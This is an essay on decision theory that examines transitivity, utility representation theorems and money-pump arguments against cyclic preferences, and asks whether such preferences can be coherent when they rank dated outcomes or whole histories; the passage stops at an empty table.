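# Intransitive preferences over time: what the utility theorems require of states, dated outcomes and histories

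## What the utility theorems assume about outcomes and time

Preferences are intransitive when they don't form a single order. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Orthodox decision theory counts such preferences as irrational. Economists and philosophers often describe a person as maximising utility, a numerical measure of how much the person wants each thing, but the theorems that justify this description apply only to preferences without cycles.

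Suppose someone moves from a village to a city, then to the coast, then back to the village, and gladly pays a removal firm each time. The moves look like a cycle of preferences if this person is ranking places to live, but they need not be one if the person is ranking whole lives, because a life with three moves differs from a life spent entirely in the village. The utility theorems do not settle which description is right, because none of them defines what an outcome is.

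### Preference, indifference and cycles

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit together with the agent's beliefs and desires, where an agent is anything, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds the subject from one comparative relation, weak preference: X is at least as preferred as Y. "Outcome" will stand here for whatever this relation ranks. Three further attitudes follow by definition:

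- The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X is at least as preferred as Y but the reverse does not hold.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y when each is at least as preferred as the other.
- The agent has a preferential gap between X and Y when neither is at least as preferred as the other.

The preference relation ranks outcomes if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two outcomes, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. It is transitive if an agent who weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, always weakly prefers X to Z too.

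In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives an everyday case in which transitivity fails. A coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar, to limit sugar intake. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Transitivity would require one lump to be at least as preferred as three, but the drinker strictly prefers three.

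Transitivity excludes more than cycles of strict preference. Another drinker with the same palate and no worries about sugar might be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. These preferences violate transitivity, even though no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start.

Completeness is a separate condition, and fewer people accept it as a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson's example is someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. To distinguish this from indifference, he makes one option slightly worse in a respect the person cares about, which he calls a souring. Someone who was indifferent will now prefer the unchanged option, but someone who couldn't compare the two may still be unable to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling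 two more people to reach the age of sixty. For economists who equate preference with choice, completeness follows automatically, since the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and on that view a person may not have made the judgement. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without violating any condition that rationality does impose, transitivity in particular.

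### The ordinal theorem

A utility function can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. A function u represents the preferences if it assigns each outcome a number so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X is at least as preferred as Y.

One half of the proof is immediate. Suppose such a function exists. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so preferences that match the numbers must be complete and transitive.

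For the other half, suppose that the preferences are complete and transitive, and let u(X) be the number of outcomes in the set, including X itself, that X is at least as preferred as. If X is at least as preferred as Y, then by transitivity every outcome that counts towards u(Y) also counts towards u(X), so u(X) is at least as large as u(Y). If X is not at least as preferred as Y, then by completeness the agent strictly prefers Y to X. Every outcome that counts towards u(X) then also counts towards u(Y), and Y itself counts towards u(Y) but not u(X), so u(Y) is larger than u(X).

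The recipe gives each of the coffee drinker's three cups a score of 2. The one-lump cup gets a point for itself and one for the two-lump cup, the two-lump cup for itself and the three-lump cup, and the three-lump cup for itself and the one-lump cup. The cups therefore tie, although the drinker has three strict preferences among them. No other assignment would work either, because it would need u(one) > u(two) > u(three) > u(one), and no number is larger than itself.

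These utilities carry information about order and nothing else. If 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking, so do 100, 2 and 0.

### Lotteries and uncertain acts

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used preferences between lotteries to measure how much more an agent wants one thing than another, developing a suggestion Frank Ramsey made in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. These preferences fix everything about the scale except its zero point and unit, so Bangkok could equally be given a utility of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

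The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns all the lotteries that one can build from a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy four axioms if and only if some utility function u on the outcomes exists such that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where pₖ is the probability that lottery L yields outcome oₖ. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. A third, continuity, means that if Y ranks between X and Z, then some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y in the agent's eyes. The remaining one, independence, means that mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking of X against Y as it was.

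Leonard Savage (1954) dropped the assumption that the agent starts from known probabilities. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, list his ingredients: possible states of the world, consequences, acts, and a preference relation over the acts. An act is a function from states to consequences. Strolling without an umbrella, for example, pairs rain with a miserable wet walk and dry weather with a comfortable one. A "state" here is a way the world might be that the agent is unsure about, not a momentary state of the kind discussed below. If the agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is a unique probability function over the states, and a utility function over the consequences, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. His first axiom, P1, is that the preference relation over acts is complete and transitive.

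All three theorems assume transitivity. The ordinal theorem's converse derives transitive preferences from a utility function, but this is informative only to someone who already knows that the agent has a utility function. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, describe a typical representation theorem as a conditional. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, which typically include transitivity, then one can represent them as the product of expected utility maximisation. They warn against reading more into the result, since one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, and it doesn't follow that the machine is one. Likewise, a utility function over someone's possible lives might exist even though that person has never compared two whole lives.

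The theorems place just as few restrictions on what the agent ranks. In both theories, transitivity applies to the outcomes themselves, because an outcome can be represented by a lottery that yields it for certain or by a Savage act that yields it whatever happens. According to EconPort's teaching page *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, the outcomes of a lottery "could be anything", including amounts of money, goods and events. Similarly, the counting argument for the ordinal theorem used nothing about the members of the set except that there were finitely many of them.

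An argument for transitivity has to come from outside the theorems. The most familiar is the money-pump argument, which holds that a trader with cyclic preferences will pay to end up where they began. It is disputed whether any theorem connects such losses with failures to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a disagreement about what preference is. Suppose someone compares cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, because a different feature stands out in each pair. Larry Temkin is among those who see no reason why such comparisons should be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better". If the agent sees a car differently depending on which car it is compared with, he argues, a full description of the option should include that. If not, the car's desirability should stay the same from one comparison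 to the next. Broome's reply depends on how much the description of an option should include, and for options that unfold over time that question has at least three answers.

### States, dated outcomes and histories

Suppose the coffee drinker has one cup on each of three mornings, Monday to Wednesday, with one, two or three lumps of sugar each time. A momentary state is how things are at one time, leaving out the date and what came before, such as a cup with two lumps. A dated outcome adds the time, such as a cup with two lumps on Tuesday. A history is the whole sequence, such as one lump on Monday, three on Tuesday and two on Wednesday. There are 3 momentary states, 3 × 3 = 9 dated outcomes and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 histories.

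| What the agent ranks | Example | Members | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary states | two lumps | 3 | 3 |
| Dated outcomes | two lumps on Tuesday | 9 | 36 |
| Histories | one lump, then three, then two | 27 | 351 |

Transitivity excludes only two patterns of strict preference over the three momentary states. The three cups form three pairs, so a drinker with a strict preference in each pair has one of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Six of these are orderings of the three cups, and the other two are cycles. In one cycle, the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. The other has all three preferences reversed. Gustafsson's drinker has one of these cycles.

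Dating outcomes loosens the constraint, and it matters most where an agent compares single rewards, such as vouchers for one cup of a given sweetness on a given morning. A drinker may want three lumps of sugar rather than one on Monday, when there is a long meeting, and one rather than three on Tuesday. Both preferences can belong to one ranking of vouchers, because they concern four different outcomes and each outcome is compared only once. They could not both belong to a ranking of undated cups, since by definition nobody strictly prefers three lumps to one and also one to three.

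Transitivity is much less restrictive still when the outcomes are whole histories. For example, a drinker who takes one, two or three lumps of sugar each morning might enjoy changing from one lump to three, from three to two, and from two to one. Over three mornings there are 27 possible histories, which the drinker ranks by the number of these changes they contain. Three histories score 2 (one-three-two, three-two-one and two-one-three), twelve score 1, and twelve score 0. This score is a utility function on the histories, so by the ordinal theorem the drinker's preferences over them are complete and transitive.

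By Wednesday, the drinker has already drunk Monday's and Tuesday's cups. After one lump on Tuesday, the drinker would rather have three than one again. After three, the drinker would rather have two than three again, and after two, one rather than two again. An observer who notes only the cups will record three over one, two over three, and one over two. This is the cycle of Gustafsson's drinker, but it comes from a ranking of the 27 histories that has no cycle. The three cups have no order of their own because how good a cup is on Wednesday depends on what was in Tuesday's.

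Getting from transitive preferences over histories to transitive preferences over momentary states requires two extra premises. The first is time separability, which says that the ranking of what happens at some dates does not depend on what happens at the others. Suppose it holds, and compare the three histories that share the same cups on Monday and Tuesday and differ only on Wednesday. Their ranking gives an ordering of the cups for Wednesday, which is transitive because the ranking of histories is, and which is the same whatever the drinker has on the earlier days. Monday and Tuesday yield orderings in the same way. The second premise is that all three orderings agree. The drinker then has a single ordering of the cups, so a cycle among momentary states is impossible.

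Neither premise is among the axioms of the three theorems. The independence axiom and Savage's second axiom, the Sure Thing Principle, can be mistaken for them because they are separability conditions too, but they concern possibilities that exclude each other. They allow the agent to judge what happens if a coin lands heads without regard to what would have happened on tails. The coin lands only one way, whereas the same person drinks both Monday's coffee and Tuesday's. Someone can accept that unrealised possibilities don't affect the value of what actually happens and still hold that yesterday's coffee affects the value of today's.

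Conversely, a consistent ordering of individual cups does not determine an ordering of sequences of cups. If a drinker prefers three lumps to two and two to one every morning, it is still open whether three, one and one over three mornings is better than two, two and one, or whether it is better for the cups to get sweeter or plainer over the week.

Economists have for some time treated sequences as things an agent can rank. David Kreps and Evan Porteus extended the von Neumann-Morgenstern approach to lotteries over sequences of future events, in a framework that also records when the agent learns a gamble's result. Pope and Selten (2010) illustrate why this timing might matter with a business opportunity that someone must take or refuse at time 0 but that yields its gain or loss only at time 10. Pope and Selten call the framework path-breaking but object to the utility theory that Kreps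 and Porteus built on it. Both pairs accept that outcomes can include time, but they disagree about which axioms are sensible when outcomes do.

Ranking histories requires a lot of the agent. Savage confined his theory to what he called small worlds. Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a world as small if the agent can always consider the consequences of a decision before making it, and large if some consequences can't be considered until they arise. Three mornings of coffee make a small world, but an adult life is a large one, so a theory that takes whole lives as its outcomes assumes people can make comparisons that they could hardly carry out.

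One natural way to choose the right set of outcomes is by what the agent cares about. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". By that definition, someone who cares only about the cup in hand ranks momentary states, someone who also cares about the date ranks dated outcomes, and the drinker who enjoys changes needs at least two mornings in the description. Which preferences must be transitive then depends on what an agent may reasonably care about, and the axioms don't specify that.

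### A cycle, a change of mind and a round trip

Discussions of intransitivity over time often run together three different things, and only one of them is a violation of the axiom.

Gustafsson's coffee drinker has cyclic preferences at a single moment. The drinker holds all three preferences before choosing anything, and none of them depends on time. Transitivity is a condition on a single preference relation, and the drinker's relation violates it.

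A preference that changes over time is different from an intransitive one. In the evening a person prefers one lump of sugar to three for the next day's cup, and in the morning prefers three to one. These are two preference relations, one for each time, and each may be transitive. If someone prefers A to B in January, B to C in June and C to A in December, the three preferences form a cycle only when pooled, and the person may never have held more than one of them at a time. Such a person may deserve criticism for being fickle or failing to plan, but not for violating transitivity.

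A series of choices that returns to its starting point is a fact about behaviour. Gustafsson describes an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts to offer: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic starts with the full professorship and pays $20 to swap it for the assistant professorship, which has a much higher salary. The academic then pays $20 to move to the associate professorship, which is more prestigious for slightly less money, and another $20 to return to the full professorship for the same reason. The academic now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer. In the story, the trades are explained by cyclic preferences that the academic holds all at the same time. Gustafsson keeps the agent's preferences constant throughout his formal decision problems so that the same explanation applies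 there.

But the same trades could have other causes. The academic might have changed their mind twice in the dean's office. Or they might have a transitive ranking of histories in which each swap of contracts is worth $20, like the drinker who enjoys changes. The second explanation is far-fetched for contracts, but much less so for places to live, jobs or holidays, where people say they value having done more than one thing. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and equating preference with choice, as some economists do, doesn't help. Three choices made at three times are evidence about a single preference relation only if the relation stayed the same in between, and they form a cycle in that relation only if the final contract counts as the same outcome as the first.

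The positions in this debate disagree about whether the last holding counts as the same outcome as the first. If the academic ranks contracts, it does, and the round trip shows that the preferences are cyclic. If the academic ranks dated contracts or entire careers, the two holdings differ and the preferences may still be transitive. The theorems apply equally well to any of these sets of outcomes, provided that the preferences over it are transitive, so they cannot establish over which set, if any, rationality requires transitivity.

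## The argument that cyclic preferences lead to a sure loss

A money-pump argument generalizes a story like the academic's $60 loss in the dean's office. The general claim is that an otherwise rational agent with cyclic preferences would, in some possible situation, knowingly pay for something they could have kept for free.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) published the original version of the story in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, and owed it to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their Mr. S. has the same preferences among the same three jobs and pays $25 for each trade. The story was only an illustration, and their main argument doesn't depend on trades. They define a rational choice as one that selects an alternative to which the agent prefers no other. Mr. S. can't make such a choice among the three jobs, because he prefers another job to whichever one he picks.

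### Why foresight blocks the standard pump

Let A be the full professorship, B the associate professorship and C the assistant professorship. The academic holds A, and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The argument needs only one payment, so suppose the dean offers C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and finally A in exchange for B and $20. Let A− be the full professorship with $20 less. If the academic prefers A to B by more than $20, they also prefer A− to B. An academic who treats each offer as if it were the only one accepts all three and ends up with A−.

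This would show little if the academic didn't know what was coming. Losing money to someone with more information isn't irrational, so a fair test has to let the academic know all the offers in advance. But then the academic can plan for them, as Frederic Schick objected in 1986. The usual way to make this objection precise is backward induction, which means predicting one's own later choices, from the last to the first, and choosing now in the light of them:

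1. If the dean offers A− for B, the academic will accept, because they prefer A− to B.
2. If the dean offers B for C, accepting will therefore lead to A−, while refusing means keeping C. The academic prefers C to A, and so presumably also to A with $20 less. They will refuse.
3. When the dean offers C for A, accepting will therefore lead to C, while refusing means keeping A. The academic prefers C and accepts.

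The academic trades once, pays nothing and ends up with a contract they prefer to the original. Their preferences are still cyclic, but nobody has exploited them.

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). His exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to three offers in all, so refusing no longer guarantees that the agent keeps what they have. In the last round the academic accepts whatever the dean offers, because he always offers something they prefer to what they have. If the academic accepted C in the first round, accepting B in the second would lead to A− in the third, while refusing B would lead the dean to offer it again and the academic to take it. They prefer A− to B, so they would accept B in the second round. If they refused C in the first round, similar reasoning shows that they would end up with B. The first choice is therefore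 also between A− and B, so the academic takes C, then B, then pays $20 to return to A.

This analysis is weakest in its prediction of what would follow a refusal. It treats refusing C at the start as a mistake, but people who have just made a mistake may have reason to expect another. Rabinowicz had claimed that only the last round could follow a mistake, and a mistake before that round would be harmless because there are no later choices to predict. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that the middle round can also follow a mistake.

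Gustafsson shows how such doubts can defeat the argument. Suppose the academic expects that after accepting C they would perversely refuse B twice and be left with C, whereas after refusing C they would choose well and get B. Since they prefer B to C, it is now rational to refuse C and a mistake to accept it. They expect to blunder only after making that mistake, and it is hard to see why that expectation would be irrational.

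### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by reversing the order of the offers, so that the payment comes first. The academic again starts with A and knows the whole plan. The dean begins by offering to take $20 and leave the academic alone with A. If the academic refuses, he offers B for A, and if they refuse that too, he offers C for A. Any acceptance ends the dealing, and an academic who refuses everything keeps A without paying. Backward induction starts from the offer of C:

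| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | What the academic does |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A (made last) | C | A | accepts, preferring C to A |
| B for A | B | C, given the choice above | accepts, preferring B to C |
| $20 to keep A (made first) | A− | B, given the choice above | accepts, preferring A− to B |

So the academic pays $20 at once, and the dean never has to make the other offers. The academic ends up with A−, though they could have kept A for free by refusing three times.

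This argument is more secure than the previous one because every choice in the last column ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call decision problems with this feature BI-terminating, where BI stands for backward induction. They need to assume only that agents who have made no mistakes so far choose rationally and expect to keep doing so as long as they make none. They don't need to assume anything about what agents would do or expect after a mistake.

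The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the academic could refuse both the $20 deal and B without making a mistake. They would still be rational when the dean offered C, so they would accept it, and they would have foreseen this when he offered B. But they prefer B to C, so refusing B was a mistake. Now suppose that refusing the $20 deal is not a mistake. The academic is then still rational when the dean offers B, and they accept it because refusing B would be a mistake. They would have foreseen this when offered the $20 deal, and they prefer A− to B. Refusing the deal is therefore a mistake, so a rational academic with these preferences pays.

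This proof fails when offers are repeated. Accepting the first trade then leads to further choices, and the academic can count on making those choices well only if accepting was rational, which is what the proof was supposed to establish.

The scheme works for longer cycles if the dean adds an offer for each further option. It can also extract far more than $20. Suppose that a one-cent difference in price never changes the academic's preferences, however much they have already paid. The dean can then plan about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, and collect just over a million dollars at the first. Gustafsson thinks the size of the loss doesn't matter, because any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is a sign of the same fault.

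### Ways of refusing to pay

Gustafsson agrees that, given the academic's preferences, it is rational to pay when the dean asks for $20. Paying is the best the academic can do then, because they can't secure A without making their later self turn down B and C, which they can't do. He criticizes the preferences themselves, since the academic can't rely on their later self because those preferences are cyclic. Brian Hedden compares the successive stages of a person's life to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each act rationally and still reach a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, whereas the academic wants the same things throughout and knows what they have already chosen.

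Arif Ahmed proposes a rule of self-regulation under which agents should avoid, where possible, any option that could lead, through permissible later choices, to a result they wouldn't choose from everything available. Nobody who could choose freely among A, A−, B and C would pick A−, since A is the same contract for less money, so under this rule the academic should refuse the $20 deal. Gustafsson holds that this doesn't undermine the proof by contradiction, and that an agent who avoids the loss by following the rule may still be irrational.

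He also constructs a pump for agents who follow Ahmed's rule. Applied to the dean's contracts, it begins with a lottery that will give the academic A, B or C with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean offers to make no further offers if the academic pays him $20. Otherwise, after the draw, the dean will offer to replace whichever contract came up with the one the academic prefers to it, for $40. If the academic still prefers the replacement at that price, they will accept, exchanging A for C, B for A, or C for B. Refusing to pay $20 now means facing the same odds with $40 less. Both prospects are worse than the original lottery, so self-regulation can't rule out either, and the academic pays the $20.

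Dougherty's argument does not rely on predictions. His Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. A vendor will offer her strawberry in return for vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Jones prefers to make each trade whatever she does about the other two. Suppose she expects to accept the later trades. If she refuses the strawberry, she will end up with two pints of vanilla and one of chocolate. If she accepts it, she will end up with one pint of each flavour and a little less money. Accepting therefore gets her a pint of strawberry instead of a pint of vanilla and the money, and she prefers the strawberry. Jones makes all three trades and ends up with the pints she started with and less money.

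This version covers fewer cases. It requires that Jones's preference between two flavours not depend on what else she has in the freezer. Dougherty admits that his argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive once they have two or more. It also doesn't apply to cycles among things that nobody can hold at the same time, such as three full-time posts.

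Jones's decisions must also not influence one another. If accepting the strawberry would cause her to accept everything else, and refusing it would cause her to refuse everything else, she should compare making all three trades with making none, and refuse the strawberry. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that a choice might damage her later rationality even if it didn't change her preferences. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't depend on either of Dougherty's conditions, so it is the better argument against cycles in general.

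### What the argument assumes

The Upfront Money Pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational only if several premises hold:

- The agent would pay something for a preferred option. Otherwise an academic could prefer A to B without being willing to give up a cent for it, and the dean would collect nothing. The payment can be a loss in any respect the agent cares about, or a small risk of one.
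- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. This premise turns the $20 into evidence against the academic.
- Agents who have made no mistake choose rationally and expect to continue. This lets the academic predict that refusing the $20 deal will lead to B.
- Preferences stay fixed during the trades. An academic who stopped preferring C to A might escape the dean, but Gustafsson counts that as a success for the argument, since they escaped by giving up the cycle.
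- The trades are possible in the order described. If the dean couldn't make these offers one after another, nobody could face the decision.
- Only what the agent can still reach matters. Because of this principle, decision-tree separability, the academic would take C at the last offer regardless of what they had refused or planned earlier. Defenders of resolute choice, who think that agents can rationally stick to a plan of refusing everything, reject it.
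- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. This extends the verdict to people who will never meet the dean.

Gustafsson deliberately limits the premise about paying for what was free to payments made to an exploiter whom the agent could have walked away from. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) had already described a problem in which foresight leads an agent with cyclic preferences to a self-defeating choice, without the disputed assumption about trust. But that agent misses a sure gain and doesn't suffer a loss, and people with sensible preferences can miss sure gains too. For example, someone might be offered one dollar after another without end, but have to return everything and pay a fee if they never stop accepting. Wherever they stop, they could have had more by stopping later.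 If missing a sure gain proved irrationality, it would be irrational to prefer more money to less.

Even if every premise holds, the argument rules out only cycles of strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that this leaves out other failures of transitivity, such as that of the coffee drinker with no worries about sugar, who has a strict preference only for three lumps over one. In 2010 Gustafsson tried to turn such preferences into a strict cycle. Suppose that which cup the drinker gets depends on which of three events occurs, and consider three lotteries, which yield these numbers of lumps:

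| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| L2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| L3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

L2 is better than L1 if event 3 occurs, and the drinker is indifferent between them otherwise, so they should prefer L2. By the same reasoning they should prefer L3 to L2 and L1 to L3, which makes a cycle. Mongin objects that preferences may depend on the event. If the drinker cares about sweetness only in event 3, they prefer L2 to L1 but are indifferent between the other pairs, so there is no cycle to exploit. In a later book, Gustafsson defends full transitivity with a money-pump argument that relies on completeness.

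### Exploitation as a symptom or as a harm

The objection to cyclic preferences would be weak if it were that they cost people money. Few people will ever meet anyone like the dean, so the losses would be rare, and Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. Gustafsson also cites evidence that people don't let themselves be money-pumped repeatedly.

Gustafsson thinks none of this matters, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. A money pump that nobody will ever run can therefore still reveal a fault in their preferences. He thinks people who revise their preferences once they notice the losses have learned the lesson of the argument.

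On one reading of the argument, exploitability is a symptom of a defect in the preferences. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes it on this reading as "indicative, not constitutive" of the defect. He compares this with what David Lewis wrote about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. For Lewis, such a person has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational however few dishonest bookmakers there are.

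If exploitability is only a symptom, it should be possible to explain what is wrong with cyclic preferences without mentioning trades. In 2013 Gustafsson proposed an explanation close to the main argument of Davidson and colleagues. He argued that someone who has to choose among A, B and C at once will prefer another option to whichever they choose. Levy objects that preferences between pairs of options need not determine preferences among three. He borrows an example from Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then seem cowardly. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, which would seem cultured and not cowardly. Levy concludes that the money-pump argument shows no defect in cyclic preferences, with or without the trades.

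His point about three-way choices doesn't carry over directly to the later Upfront Money Pump, because each decision in that pump is between two results, given the academic's predictions. An academic could still reply that knowing about all three contracts changes how they compare any two of them. They would then have to explain why a contract is a different outcome when they know about all three than when they simply choose between two.

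Even Rabinowicz, who devised several of these pumps, questioned in *Money Pump with Foresight* whether an exploitable agent must be irrational, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open. Treating exploitation as a symptom of irrationality answers the worry that nobody will run the pump. But the argument then depends mainly on the premise that paying for what was free reveals a fault, and that premise presupposes an account of when two outcomes are the same.

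### Assumptions that depend on what the outcomes are

Three of the premises apply to any outcomes: that the agent would pay for a preferred option, that they can trust their later choices as long as they make no mistake, and that irrationality in one possible situation counts as irrationality in all of them. The other four depend on what the agent ranks.

The academic pays for something they could have kept for free only if they end up with the same outcome they started with, apart from the payment. A traveller who pays to go round a cycle of cities, and enjoys it, would deny that returning to the first city is the same outcome as never leaving it. This reply is harder to use against the Upfront Money Pump, because no contract changes hands.

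Dates can still make a difference there. Someone might rather pay $20 to settle on A now than get A for free after more haggling. They could then rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as A− now, B at the next offer, C at the last offer, and A after refusing everything. These preferences contain no cycle, and the $20 buys an earlier settlement.

Whether preferences have stayed fixed also depends on how one describes their objects. Davidson and colleagues consider someone who prefers x to y and y to z at one time, and z to x at another. They say that if valuations change with time, x at the earlier time and x at the later time are different alternatives, so transitivity is not violated. If this reasoning applied without restriction, Mr. S's choices would not show a violation either. But they treat preferences as dispositions that last over a period, so they take his choices as evidence of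 a cycle unless he has changed his mind.

If outcomes are whole histories, the required trades may be impossible. The dean can offer a full professorship to someone who has never been an associate professor, but he can't offer that person a full professorship that follows years as an associate professor. Gustafsson acknowledges that the premise about possible trades is substantial, because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the required sequence.

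Finally, the principle that only reachable outcomes matter rules out much less if those outcomes include the past. An academic who can still reach "A after refusing two offers" can take the refusals into account while considering only reachable outcomes. Similarly, they might prefer A− to B but prefer B to "A− when I could have kept A", and so refuse to pay the dean. To block this reply, Gustafsson must restrict which differences between outcomes an agent may rationally care about.

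## The defence that preferences attach to whole histories

Someone who pays to travel in a circle can accept the transitivity axiom and deny having broken it. On this defence, the axiom applies to whole histories, and a history with a round trip is a different outcome from one spent at home. Which cases the defence covers depends on what the person cares about and on which outcomes are still in the future.

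### Coming back to the same state

In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that an agent with circular preferences over momentary states need not lose anything by going round the circle. The agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. By stipulation, it cares only about which state it is in, and not about the date, the route it took or how often it has been there before. If it goes from A to B to C and back to A, it is exactly where it started, so by its own standards it has lost nothing, even after ten thousand laps.

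The defence can answer the objection that the laps cost money. If the agent cares about money, A with $10 and A with $7 are different states, and the original description omitted that difference. At $1 per move, the agent goes from A with $10 to B with $9, then to C with $8, then to A with $7. Nostalgebraist pictures the full set of states as a helix, on which each lap comes back to the same letter at a lower level. To return to A with $10, the agent would need $3 that the moves don't supply. So if the agent is worse off after a lap, it hasn't returned to the state it started in.

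Nostalgebraist adds that an agent able to plan would see the loss coming and avoid it. Preferring one state to another doesn't commit anyone to moving there at every opportunity. Suppose someone in A likes C best and B least, and can reach C only through B. They should go to B, but an agent that never moved to a less preferred state would never reach C. According to nostalgebraist, the money pump works only on agents with this limitation, so it reveals an inability to plan rather than a fault in their preferences.

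That goes too far, because although foresight saved the academic from the standard pump, in the Upfront Money Pump the academic plans ahead and pays $20 because of what the plan predicts. It is also unclear what a planner on the helix should do. It shouldn't go all the way to A with $7, but wherever it stops, it prefers one of the other states. In a footnote, nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the real trouble with cyclic preferences, since a plan has nothing definite to aim at without an overall ranking. The post is meant only to question the usual case against cyclic preferences, not to defend them.

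In this argument, both sides must use Gustafsson's definition of a final outcome. If the agent cares about routes, the outcome "in A" must be described as "in A after such-and-such a route", and outcomes described this way are histories.

### Taxi rides between three cities

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a well-known example of circular preferences, which he credits to Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would have done strictly better. Staying put would have left the person in the same city with more money. In reply to the objection that somebody else now has the money, he points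 out that the person also lost time, which nobody else gained.

A passenger might like the rides, a case Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. For that passenger the time isn't wasted, and staying at home is worse in one respect. Whether a strategy is dominated therefore depends on the list of things the person values. Yudkowsky makes the list explicit in another example, in which Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, makes three trades, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she cares only about fruit, she has clearly done worse. If she also enjoys haggling, she has given up 3 apples for three enjoyable trades, and it is no longer obvious that she should have declined them.

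Yudkowsky comes nearest to this question when he discusses people who choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million and say they value feeling certain. He accepts that they may really value it. But in his example the feeling lasts a minute, and he thinks it is a poor reason to give up a good chance of another $4 million, though it might be reason enough when buying a stuffed animal. By that standard, taxi rides are reasonable if the pleasure is worth the fare. The passenger's defence is stronger, because Yudkowsky holds that feelings about probabilities don't fit into expected utility theory, whereas a taxi ride is an ordinary event that a history can include.

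Yudkowsky used the same cities in a talk at Stanford, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces in abridged form. He argues there that people who won't spend money on rides in literal circles must have ordered preferences. Even if he is right, people who do pay to go in circles may also have ordered preferences, over something other than cities.

The essay *consistencies as meta preferences* describes someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose. This person spends time and money travelling in a circle, and it makes sense for them to do so. They want to be in each city at certain times and would happily skip the rides, so dated outcomes are enough to describe what they want. Someone who enjoys the rides might make the same trips, so the movements alone don't show which kind of person one is watching. The essay concludes that one must also know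 which of their shifting preferences people would want to keep. For example, a person whose favourite film depends on their mood may have no wish to be rid of their moods.

### A traveller without regrets

Suppose a traveller moves among cities A, B and C, and likes all three equally. Each change of city is worth 3 to the traveller and each fare costs 1, so every change brings a net gain of 2. The traveller spends the first of four days in A, which leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible histories:

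| Changes of city | Number of histories | Example | Value of the changes | Fares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
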